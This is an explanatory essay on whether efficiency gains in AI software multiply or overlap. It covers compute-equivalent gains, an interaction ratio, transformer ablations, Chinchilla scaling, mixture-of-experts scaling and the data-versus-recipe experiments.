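# Do efficiency gains in AI software multiply or overlap?

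## Compute-equivalent gains and the test for whether they multiply

Software progress in artificial intelligence is the part of progress that comes from better methods and data rather than more computing power. It happens at several stages of a system's life. A language model first learns to predict text in pretraining, which is long and expensive. In post-training, developers train it further, for instance to follow instructions or solve problems. Engineers may then add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or a procedure for working. They can also make inference, the running of the finished model, cheaper. Forecasters who want a single figure for all of this tend to express each gain as a factor, such as 3x or 10x, and multiply the factors. The product is correct only if each improvement gives the same factor when combined with the others as it does alone.

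These examples show how large each kind of gain can be. In pretraining, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that switching to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was worth about 7.2 times as much training compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. For post-training, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate a gain of more than 130x for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and ratings. They base this on three language benchmarks where a small InstructGPT beat an original GPT-3 with 130 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Their scaffolding examples include LATS, which has a model search through a tree of candidate answers and reflect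 on each. It gained more than 10x on a programming benchmark but used about 80 times as much inference compute. For inference, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that the cost of scoring about 50% on a set of competition mathematics problems fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years. That figure combines the effects of many changes.

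### A common unit

The figures for the transformer, InstructGPT and LATS are compute-equivalent gains. To calculate one, as Davidson and colleagues define the term, researchers measure a model's performance at training compute C, with and without the improvement. They then estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher performance. The gain is C′/C.

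The third step is the hardest because few developers train the larger unimproved model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and often gave only a lower bound. For example, if an improved small model beats an unimproved model that took 20 times the compute, the gain exceeds 20x. In other cases they interpolated. In one mathematics study, about 200 times more pretraining compute raised the score from 52% to 72%, and a better way of training the program that checks solutions raised it by 8 points at constant compute. They assumed that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which makes the better checker equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

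Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the software. A developer who uses 10^25 operations with software that is 4x better than some reference has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, represents a software improvement as a parallel sideways shift in the line that plots capability against compute. Epoch AI also notes that the definition breaks down somewhat for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, which looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. But the gain depends on the larger model, so distillation doesn't give a developer capabilities beyond what its largest training run could already reach.

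Compute-equivalent gains are factors, so forecasters usually work in logarithms. Adding the logarithms of two gains is equivalent to multiplying the gains. For example, 3x is about half an order of magnitude and 10x is one, so together they make about one and a half, or 30x. Stacking gains in orders of magnitude on a chart therefore means assuming that they multiply.

### Who multiplies

Ho and colleagues supply the standard multiplicative model, for pretraining only. They start from a scaling law, an equation for how a model's error falls as it grows:

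L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replace N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow at a constant yearly rate as methods improve, even if N and D stay fixed. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute is proportional to the product of effective parameters and effective data, and its growth rate is the sum of theirs: g_C = g_N + g_D. If better methods doubled both effective parameters and effective data every two years, effective compute would double every year.

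Ho and colleagues fitted variants of this model to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which compounds to a gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same years. They multiply the two gains, 4.3 and 6 orders of magnitude, to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.

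Ho and colleagues got their total by fitting an overall rate to real models, not by measuring innovations one at a time and multiplying the results. Those models already contained any overlaps between innovations, such as a better optimizer and a better architecture, so overlap by itself should not inflate the 22,000x. It is less certain that the rate holds at every scale of compute, as the estimate assumes. They observed no gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x, in their data, and they thought it likely that some innovations help less as models grow while others do little for small models. They also compare the transformer's 7.2x with the total and conclude that it accounts for about 20% of algorithmic progress. That share is a ratio of logarithms, so it has a clear meaning only if the transformer's factor multiplies with the rest.

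Aschenbrenner widened the count beyond pretraining. In Situational Awareness, he counts the orders of magnitude gained between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Physical compute grew by 3,000x to 10,000x, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and he estimates that algorithmic efficiencies added another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. His third category, "unhobbling", covers changes that release abilities a model already has, such as training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools, scaffolds and longer context. He gives compute equivalents for some of these, more than 100x for human feedback and more than 10x for step-by-step reasoning, but leaves them out of the total. He lists unhobbling as a separate "plus", which he concedes is hard to put on the same scale but judges to be of roughly similar magnitude. His projection for the four years after GPT-4 has the same form, with 3 to 6 orders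 of magnitude (his best guess is 5) plus unhobbling.

Other forecasters do combine everything into one number. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, multiplies 3.5x a year from training compute by 4.5x a year from algorithms to get 16x. The algorithms figure includes reinforcement learning and other gains that appear only on practical tasks. Redwood treats the combined figure as a useful baseline that loses some detail. A related Redwood essay, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, puts the rate at about 15x a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, and its median guess for the first year after full automation of AI research is 6 orders of magnitude. Over a range that large, a modest error in each factor becomes a very large error in the product. The error also carries over into forecasts of a self-reinforcing software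 boom, which depend on whether doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

### When factors should multiply

There is a good argument for multiplying, and it rests on arithmetic. The cost of getting a task done with a language model breaks down exactly:

cost per task = tokens needed × operations per token × cost per operation

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Suppose one team trains a model to reach its answers in half as many tokens, another halves the operations per token, and a third halves the price of an operation. If each change leaves the other two quantities unchanged, the task now costs an eighth as much, and no joint experiment is needed to show this. The relation between compute, parameters and data in the model of Ho and colleagues has the same structure.

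The proviso matters because an improvement to one term can change another. An engineer who shrinks a model to halve the operations per token may find that the smaller model needs 50% more tokens to reach a correct answer. The identity still holds, since the three new terms multiply to the new cost, but the forecast is wrong because it used a gain measured with the other terms fixed. Two improvements can also easily affect the same term. Multiplying gains is therefore safest for changes as different as a cheaper chip and a shorter answer, and much less safe for two techniques that both raise the share of correct answers.

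The main argument against multiplying concerns that last case, because the gains from two fixes for the same weakness cannot both be counted in full. For example, a model might fail 30 of 100 mathematics problems, 20 of them because of arithmetic slips. A calculator would prevent most of these slips. So would asking the model many times and submitting its most common answer, since slips tend to differ between attempts. If each fix alone recovers 15 of those 20 problems, the two together can recover at most 20, so the second adds at most 5.

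Davidson and colleagues suspected this kind of overlap among techniques applied after pretraining. They expected the combined gain on any one task to fall well below the product of the separate gains, partly because that product quickly becomes implausible. Most of the techniques they surveyed gained more than 5x and some more than 20x, and four techniques at 20x would multiply to 160,000x. This argument is suggestive at best, because the separate gains came from different benchmarks and models. They said that too few studies reported both individual and combined results to settle the question.

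Improvements can also make each other more valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds some of the time, because it strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. Small models likewise struggled to learn to use tools in one of the studies that Davidson and colleagues reviewed. In both cases, a better pretrained model would make the later step more valuable, so multiplying the separately measured gains would understate their combined effect.

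### The interaction ratio

A single number can express all three outcomes. Let F(A) be the gain from adding improvement A alone to an old baseline, F(B) the gain from adding B alone, and F(AB) the gain from adding both, each measured against that same baseline. The interaction ratio is

I = F(AB) / (F(A) × F(B))

If the ratio I equals 1, the gains multiply. If I is below 1, the gains overlap because the improvements partly duplicate each other. If I is above 1, the improvements complement each other.

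F(A) and F(B) come from addition tests. Researchers often work from the other end and take one improvement at a time out of a modern system, which they call an ablation. The result is a removal test, and it measures something different. Taking A out of a system that has both leaves B alone, so the apparent worth of A is F(AB)/F(B). The apparent worth of B is F(AB)/F(A). Multiplying the two gives

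[F(AB)/F(B)] × [F(AB)/F(A)] = F(AB)² / (F(A) × F(B)) = F(AB) × I

The product of the two addition tests, by the definition of I, is F(AB)/I. Addition tests and removal tests therefore miss the true joint gain by the same factor, in opposite directions. Two invented cases with the same joint gain of 4x show how far apart they can be:

| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | I | Product of additions | Product of removals |
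|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 3x | 3x | 4x | 0.44 | 9x | 1.8x |
| Complementarity | 1.2x | 1.2x | 4x | 2.8 | 1.4x | 11x |

In the overlap case, either improvement alone gives most of the combined 4x gain. Each gives 3x when added to the old baseline, so a forecaster who multiplies the two gains expects 9x. Removing either from the finished system raises the compute needed by only a third (4/3, or 1.33x), because the other still gives 3x, and a researcher who multiplies the two losses gets 1.8x. In the complementary case, each improvement gives only 1.2x when added to the old baseline, but removing either from the finished system reduces the gain from 4x to 1.2x, a loss of 3.3x. Multiplying the two losses gives 11x.

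A mismatch between the product of separate gains and the joint gain can therefore be interpreted only if we know which test produced the separate figures. Forethought, citing *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), reports that a group of transformer changes gave a joint gain of 1.3x, while multiplying their separate gains predicted 3.5x. A product that is too high suggests overlap if each change was measured by adding it to an old baseline, but complementarity if each was measured by removing it from a modern system.

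The geometric mean of the products from the two sets of tests equals the joint gain exactly (the square root of 9 × 1.78 is 4). This also works for longer lists of improvements if they interact only in pairs, but it fails when three or more depend on one another. For example, if three improvements do nothing singly or in pairs but give 4x together, the product is 1x for additions and 64x for removals, so the geometric mean is 8x rather than the true 4x.

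Measuring I takes four systems: one with neither improvement, one with A, one with B, and one with both. Published results often cover only three. Developers commonly report a ladder, adding improvements in sequence and recording the total after each step. Situational Awareness includes an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's set of agent tasks, GPT-4 went from 5% as a base model to 20% with the post-training it had at release, and then to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and a scaffold. If each step is converted into a compute-equivalent gain, the gains multiply to the right total whatever the interaction, because each step starts where the previous one ended. But the gain credited to each improvement depends on the order in which they were added. This ladder has no score for the base model with the same tools and scaffold, so it can't be used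 to calculate I.

### Yardsticks and scale

The same pair of improvements can have different interaction ratios on different measures of performance. Even the gain from a single improvement varies enormously between benchmarks. Minerva is a Google model that researchers made by training an existing model further on carefully cleaned scientific text. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from that training at 1,700x on MATH, a set of competition problems, 67x on a set of university course problems, and 5x on GSM8k, a set of easier word problems. When Minerva also generated many answers to each problem and submitted the most common one, the estimate rose to 1,200,000x on MATH but only to 6x on GSM8k. Answer voting therefore multiplied the gain by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8k. Davidson and colleagues found some of these numbers implausibly high. A compute-equivalent gain can be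 large simply because extra pretraining does little for that benchmark, which makes any other improvement look enormous by comparison.

Converting scores into compute can create an interaction, too. Suppose a model scores 40%, A adds ten points, B adds ten points, and both together add twenty. Measured in points, A and B don't interact. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, the gains are 10x, 10x and 100x, so they multiply. But if the compute curve flattens so that the second ten points take a thirtyfold increase, the same scores give a joint gain of 300x, and I is 3.

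Ho and colleagues measure progress by loss, which misses some improvements altogether. Redwood Research lists longer context, reinforcement learning, better inference code and scaffolding among the changes that can help on practical tasks without lowering the loss. It adds that companies may be able to trade gains in loss against these practical gains, which would make the split between them hard to see from outside. Counting the cost of inference can also reverse the ranking of methods. LATS gave a gain equivalent to more than 10x the training compute but used about 80 times the inference compute, so a company that pays for every answer might do better with a larger model and no scaffold.

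Training gains and inference gains also apply to different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models them as two separate stocks. Training efficiency combines with training compute to produce capabilities, while inference efficiency multiplies the compute that runs the models. In this model, a 10x gain of each kind gives ten times the effective compute for training and ten times the effective compute for running models, not 100 times for either. Anyone who multiplies the two gains has to specify what quantity the product measures.

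Some efficiency gains are the same size at every level of training compute, while others depend on scale. Forethought describes a hypothetical algorithm with a gain of 2x at 10^15 operations and 1,000x at 10^25. In a real comparison that Epoch AI cites, the gain from using a modern transformer instead of an LSTM, an older architecture, was 6.3x at 10^15 operations and 26x at 3 × 10^16. The transformer's gain changes much less in the model of Ho and colleagues, from 6.6x at 10^22 operations to 7.2x at 10^25. When a gain depends on scale, the two lines in Epoch AI's picture are no longer parallel.

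Davidson and colleagues point to a resulting ambiguity. The gain can be defined as the extra compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one, or as the compute an improved model could save while matching the unimproved one. Both definitions are valid, but they give different values for a scale-dependent gain. The choice between them can even change whether two gains multiply. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, starting from zero at 10^20 operations. Improvement A acts like ten times more compute everywhere. Improvement B makes the curve steeper, so that each tenfold increase adds 12 points. At 10^25 operations, the unimproved model scores 50, the model with either A or B scores 60, and the model with both scores 72. The unimproved model would need ten times the compute to score 60 and about 158 times to score 72, so I is 1.58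 and the improvements are complements. If the gains are instead measured as compute saved at a score of 50, A saves a factor of 10, B saves a factor of 6.8, and both together save a factor of 68, which is their exact product.

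## Removing transformer improvements one at a time and together

Today's transformers differ in many small ways from the one that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Researchers can test whether the gains from these refinements multiply by removing them from a small modern model one at a time, then all at once, and comparing the results. Hans Gundlach and six colleagues did this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised). The product of the separate gains was larger than the gain from all the refinements together. They also found that the largest gain they studied, from the switch to the transformer itself, grows with training compute.

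### The removal tests

Gundlach and colleagues started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny compared with any commercial language model. They trained it on C4, a public collection of web text, with 20 tokens per parameter. In each test they replaced one modern component with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss all the altered models could reach. It is a poor score, equivalent to picking each next token from about 200 equally likely candidates.

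Replacing a component can change the best learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they tried three learning rates for each altered model, spaced by factors of about 1.8, and searched more widely when the best one was not the default. They found these gains:

| Modern component | Replacement | Compute saved by the modern one |
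|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block (pre-RMSNorm) | Normalisation after each block (post-layernorm) | about 2x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | under 1.05x |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67x |

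Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network, and position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. The activation function is the nonlinear step inside each layer. The schedule sets how the learning rate falls during training, and the optimizer is the rule that turns errors into parameter updates.

For the joint test, the researchers built a "Retro Transformer" that resembles the 2017 design, with older versions of the first four components in the table but the same AdamW optimizer. The four separate efficiency gains multiply to 3.55x, but the modern transformer's measured gain over the Retro Transformer was only 1.33x. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. In that comparison, the separate gains multiply to 21.7x, and the measured gain was 7.9x.

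### One shortfall counted twice

The two shortfalls are almost the same size (3.55/1.33 = 2.67 and 21.7/7.9 = 2.75) because the second comparison largely repeats the first. The researchers predicted 21.7x by multiplying the same separate gains, which combine to 3.55x, by the gain from replacing an LSTM with the Retro Transformer, which works out at about 6.1x (21.7/3.55). The measured 7.9x includes nearly the same step, at about 5.9x (7.9/1.33). Dividing the prediction by the measurement nearly cancels that step and leaves the original mismatch between 3.55x and 1.33x. The LSTM comparison therefore adds little independent evidence that gains fail to multiply.

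The mismatch also depends on how the gains are measured. The separate gains come from the training curves of individual models, whereas the 1.33x and 7.9x come from lines fitted through the best results of models of many sizes. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that the individual training curves give joint gains of 2.7x between the modern and Retro transformers and 5.9x between the modern transformer and the LSTM.

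On training curves, the product of the four separate gains is 3.55x and the measured combined gain is 2.7x, so the product is too high by a factor of only 1.3. Overestimating each separate gain by 7% would be enough to cause that. Comparing the measured 5.9x with the original prediction of 21.7x would mix the two methods, because the prediction includes a 6.1x LSTM step that appears to come from the fitted lines. On training curves that step is only 2.2x (5.9/2.7), which lowers the prediction to about 7.8x, again too high by a factor of 1.3.

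There are two reasons to be wary of the 1.33x. First, loss falls very slowly with compute. On the fitted line for the modern transformer, a 1.33x difference in compute near the threshold changes loss by only about 0.09, so a small error in either line can change the ratio a lot. Second, tuning was uneven. For the fitted lines, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes for both the modern and the Retro transformer, but they usually tried only three for models with a single altered component. If those models were further from their best settings, each removal looked more harmful than it was, and the errors multiplied.

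### Complements that look like overlap

The separate gains for the four components all come from removal tests, where a product of the separate gains above the joint gain points to complementarity. This is an inference from the arithmetic of the interaction ratio, and the researchers do not put it in those terms. Gundlach and colleagues call the gains "sub-multiplicative", and Forethought describes the tests as separate "additions" that fail to multiply. Either description could lead a reader to conclude that the improvements overlap.

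Their own explanation supports it, though. They compare the Retro Transformer with a Model T, the early Ford car. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in the original, because the parts around it do not suit it. Testing old parts by fitting them into a modern car one at a time would therefore exaggerate how bad each one was. In this comparison, parts work best with the parts designed to go with them, and they are not redundant. The researchers also give the example of Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, which makes transformers more efficient even though most of the best LSTMs used simpler optimizers.

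If the four components interact only in pairs, the product of all their pairwise interaction ratios equals the product of the removals divided by the joint gain. This ratio is 2.67 with the fitted lines and 1.31 with the training curves. Under the same assumption, adding each modern component alone to the Retro Transformer would have produced separate gains that multiply to about 0.5x using the fitted lines, or 2.1x using the training curves. The 0.5x is hard to believe, because it would mean that the modern components tend to make the 2017 design worse when added one at a time. This is another reason to prefer the smaller mismatch. The researchers did not run these addition tests, which would take little compute at this scale and would settle the question.

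Multiplying ablation results from a modern system will overstate the joint gain, whatever the interaction is called. But these results do not support the idea that each new improvement is worth less because earlier ones already provide part of its benefit. If anything, a forecaster who had added each component to the 2017 design separately and multiplied the gains would have underestimated the joint gain.

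### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 10x from their small-scale experiments, including the ablations, and less than another 10x from innovations they found in the literature. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000x. The gap may exist because some gains are small in small models and much larger in big ones.

To check, the researchers trained LSTMs and both kinds of transformer at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each architecture they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and fitted

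L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model can reach. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

A higher exponent produces a gain that grows with compute. If we set the two fitted losses equal, the LSTM compute needed to match a transformer trained with compute C is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is proportional to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies this gain by about 2.4, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 15.

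This means that software and hardware gains don't simply multiply either. Suppose a developer replaces an LSTM with a transformer and also trains with a thousand times more compute. The joint gain is about 15 times the product of the architecture's original gain and the thousandfold increase, so the interaction ratio is about 15. Effective compute assumes a ratio of 1. The gain from replacing the Retro transformer with the modern one grows by only about 1.1x per tenfold increase in compute. The choice between AdamW and SGD also had little effect on the exponent. The researchers did not run separate scaling experiments for the other small components, but the similar exponents of the two transformers suggest that those gains stay roughly constant as compute increases.

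*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses the translation results in the original 2017 transformer paper as a rough outside check on the transformer's gain at larger scale. The best earlier English-to-German system without a transformer took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, while a small transformer that did better took 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of more than 20x. On English-to-French, a larger transformer matched a group of convolutional networks that had taken about 50 times as much compute. Forethought reports a gain of about 91x over an LSTM at the compute of the original transformer, based on the fits in the first version of the Gundlach paper. Translation is a different task and the older systems were not all LSTMs, so the two estimates agree only loosely, but both are far above the single-digit gains at the smallest scales.

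Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models at two sizes to compare techniques that help at any scale with techniques whose benefits depend on compute. The first group, which includes rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent techniques made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. Ablations in small models can therefore be misleading about whether a technique helps, as well as how much.

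### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

Developers also have to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, a DeepMind study introducing the Chinchilla model found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the difference to the Kaplan study's small models, its exclusion of the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and its fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

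Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change without training any models. They took as correct the Chinchilla study's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For any budget, they calculated the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, then the compute a developer using the best split would need to reach the same loss.

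At 10^24 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, while the formula's best split is about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. A well-balanced model can match the Kaplan one with about 18 times less compute. This gain falls to about 7x at 10^23 operations and almost disappears at 10^19, where the two rules nearly agree, so a comparison at that scale would show almost no benefit from switching. At smaller scales the gain rises again, to about 2.6x at 10^16.

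### Extrapolating to 3,360x

Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to 2023 compute budgets and get a total gain over an LSTM of 3,360x. In orders of magnitude, this is about four-fifths of Ho and colleagues' 22,000x, but the latter is still 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small innovations may explain the difference.

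Most of this figure comes from comparing the fitted lines for the LSTM and the transformers. That comparison measures the components jointly, so interaction between them is not the main uncertainty. The researchers scaled down the gains from small components to match the measured joint gain. The Kaplan calculation mainly divides the credit. The researchers treat an early transformer as a Retro Transformer with a penalty for poor balance, and the later change to Chinchilla's rule removes that penalty. They also multiply in a gain of at most 2x for an architecture called mixture of experts, but they took that gain from the literature and did not test it jointly with the rest.

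Extrapolation is a much larger source of error. The biggest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10^17 operations. A run of 10^23 operations, modest for a leading developer in 2023, is half a million times larger. The researchers tested how much the total changes if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% wider or narrower. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The second range overstates the uncertainty because it includes lines that don't fit the measured losses, but even the first spans a factor of 74. In every case, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the progress.

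The statistical error on the fitted exponents is at most 0.001, but the researchers expect larger errors from tuning and the choice of data. The gap between the exponents is only 0.026, and another team that trained transformers found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, a spread more than half as large. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Removing dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x for the same period, twice the current figure.

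The estimate also covers only part of software progress. It is based on pretraining loss, so it leaves out post-training and scaffolds. It does not count gains from FlashAttention, which speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, or from changes that mainly make training more stable. The researchers also did not vary the training data, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress.

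### Progress relative to what?

When gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference. A developer who invented nothing for four years but trained the same modern transformer with 4.2 times more compute each year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use for frontier models, would end up using 311 times as much compute. According to the fitted exponents, the transformer's gain over an LSTM would grow by a factor of 9.3 over those four years, or about 75% a year. Measured against the developer's original transformer, there would be no algorithmic progress.

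The LSTM figure correctly measures only how much compute an LSTM would need to match the latest model. That amount rises as budgets grow, even if the algorithm stays the same. It is therefore a poor measure of how quickly researchers are finding better algorithms, and a forecaster who extends the trend is partly forecasting budgets. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the steady progress earlier studies attributed to time came from steadily growing compute. If so, the gains at a fixed level of compute would be much smaller, which matters for whether advances in software research can speed up further research.

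Data from models already in use cannot yet distinguish between the two explanations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attempts to estimate algorithmic progress from benchmark scores by looking for newer models that match older ones with less compute. The older models covered too few orders of magnitude of compute to analyse whether gains depend on scale.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture of experts is a useful second case because several teams have measured its gain at much larger scales. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have far more parameters without a matching increase in operations.

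Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as constant, at no more than 2x. Under that assumption, progress measured against a dense modern transformer stops once developers have adopted the design. Forethought disagrees, citing two sets of scaling experiments to argue that the gain is probably larger than 2x and grows with compute.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the efficiency gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones rises as a power of compute, and as the model uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. Their fitted equation predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 operations for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per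 token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and scored slightly better on a set of tests, with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that scale, but it is only one pair of models, so the evidence that the gain grows still comes from the smaller runs.

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) ran over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, varying the size of the experts. They estimate that, with the best settings, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 operations matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Extrapolating far beyond their experiments, they estimate that the gain exceeds 40x above 10^25 operations.

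The earlier *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) concluded instead that the benefit of adding experts shrinks as the underlying model grows, though it remains positive up to a base size of over 900 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the conflict to the amount of training data. The earlier study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so its larger models were increasingly undertrained, and mixture-of-experts models need longer training to show their advantage. When mixture-of-experts and dense models each get the best amount of data for their compute budget, the mixture-of-experts advantage grows with scale. As with Kaplan's rule, a poor split between model size and data at large scale distorts the comparison between architectures.

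The growth rates implied by these fits are far lower than the transformer's growth over the LSTM:

| Change | Reported gain | Approximate growth per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 | 2.4x |
| Retro to modern transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.33x at a loss of 5.3 | 1.1x |
| Dense to mixture of experts (Tian and colleagues) | over 7x at 10^22 operations | 1.26x |
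| Dense to mixture of experts (Krajewski and colleagues) | 20x at 10^20, over 40x beyond 10^25 | 1.15x |

The size of the gain is still uncertain. At 10^20 operations, the equation of Tian and colleagues gives roughly 4x for the design they tested, compared with 20x from Krajewski and colleagues. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) illustrates its results with a 40% saving at the same compute, or a gain of 1.7x. These differences are probably due partly to the number and size of the experts, and partly to how carefully each team tuned the dense and mixture-of-experts models. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post about the Gundlach paper, argued that many published comparisons underestimate the gain because the two designs need very different amounts of data per active parameter. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts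 Transformers* (2026), describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not the exponents. The gain would then be close to constant, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

They also defend the 2x figure by arguing that the better methods for scaling up experts came after 2023, when their study period ended. The assumption of a constant gain looks weak for later years. If compute grows by 4.2x a year and the growth rates in the table hold, mixture of experts alone would produce progress of about 9% to 16% a year relative to a dense transformer, even with no new inventions.

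## Pairing old and new training data with old and new model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues changed the model and kept the training text fixed, but developers have improved both. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, points out that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 yet performs far better, which he credits almost entirely to its data. He proposed training an old recipe and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute each time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report a larger version of that experiment. They conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent, but the combined gain they report is well below the product of the separate gains.

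### The grid

Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The oldest recipe is GPT-2's, and the newest is from OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses a trained classifier to pick out text that improves models. Patel and Han trained all 49 pairings of recipe and collection with up to 10^19 operations.

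They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. Loss on a fixed text would have favored models whose training data resembled that text.

Patel and Han convert scores to compute-equivalent gains by measuring the horizontal distance between two lines on a plot of score against compute. At a budget of 10^19 operations, they estimate a six-year gain of 12.0x from data and 3.7x from model recipes.

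They describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of the two factors. In orders of magnitude, data contributed 1.08 and recipes 0.57, so data contributed 1.9 times as much, or about two-thirds of the total if the two gains multiply.

### The joint gain

If the model and data gains multiplied, six years of progress would amount to about 44x. Patel and Han also give yearly rates: 1.24x for models, 1.51x for data, and 1.57x for both together. The first two multiply to 1.87x a year, which compounds to about 43x over six years. The joint rate compounds to only about 15x, about a third as much.

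This looks like overlap, but it may not be. Patel and Han do not say which recipe they held fixed when they measured the data gain, or which text collection they held fixed when they measured the model gain. As with the component ablations, the same shortfall can have opposite meanings:

| Partner held fixed | New recipe on 2019 data | New data with 2019 recipe | Both | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
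| The 2019 one | 3.7x | 12x | 15x | 0.34 |
| The 2025 one | 1.25x | 4x | 15x | 3 |

If the published gains come from addition tests (first row), the new recipe gives a 3.7x gain on old data but only 1.25x on new data. If they come from removal tests (second row), the new recipe helps little on old data and much more on new data.

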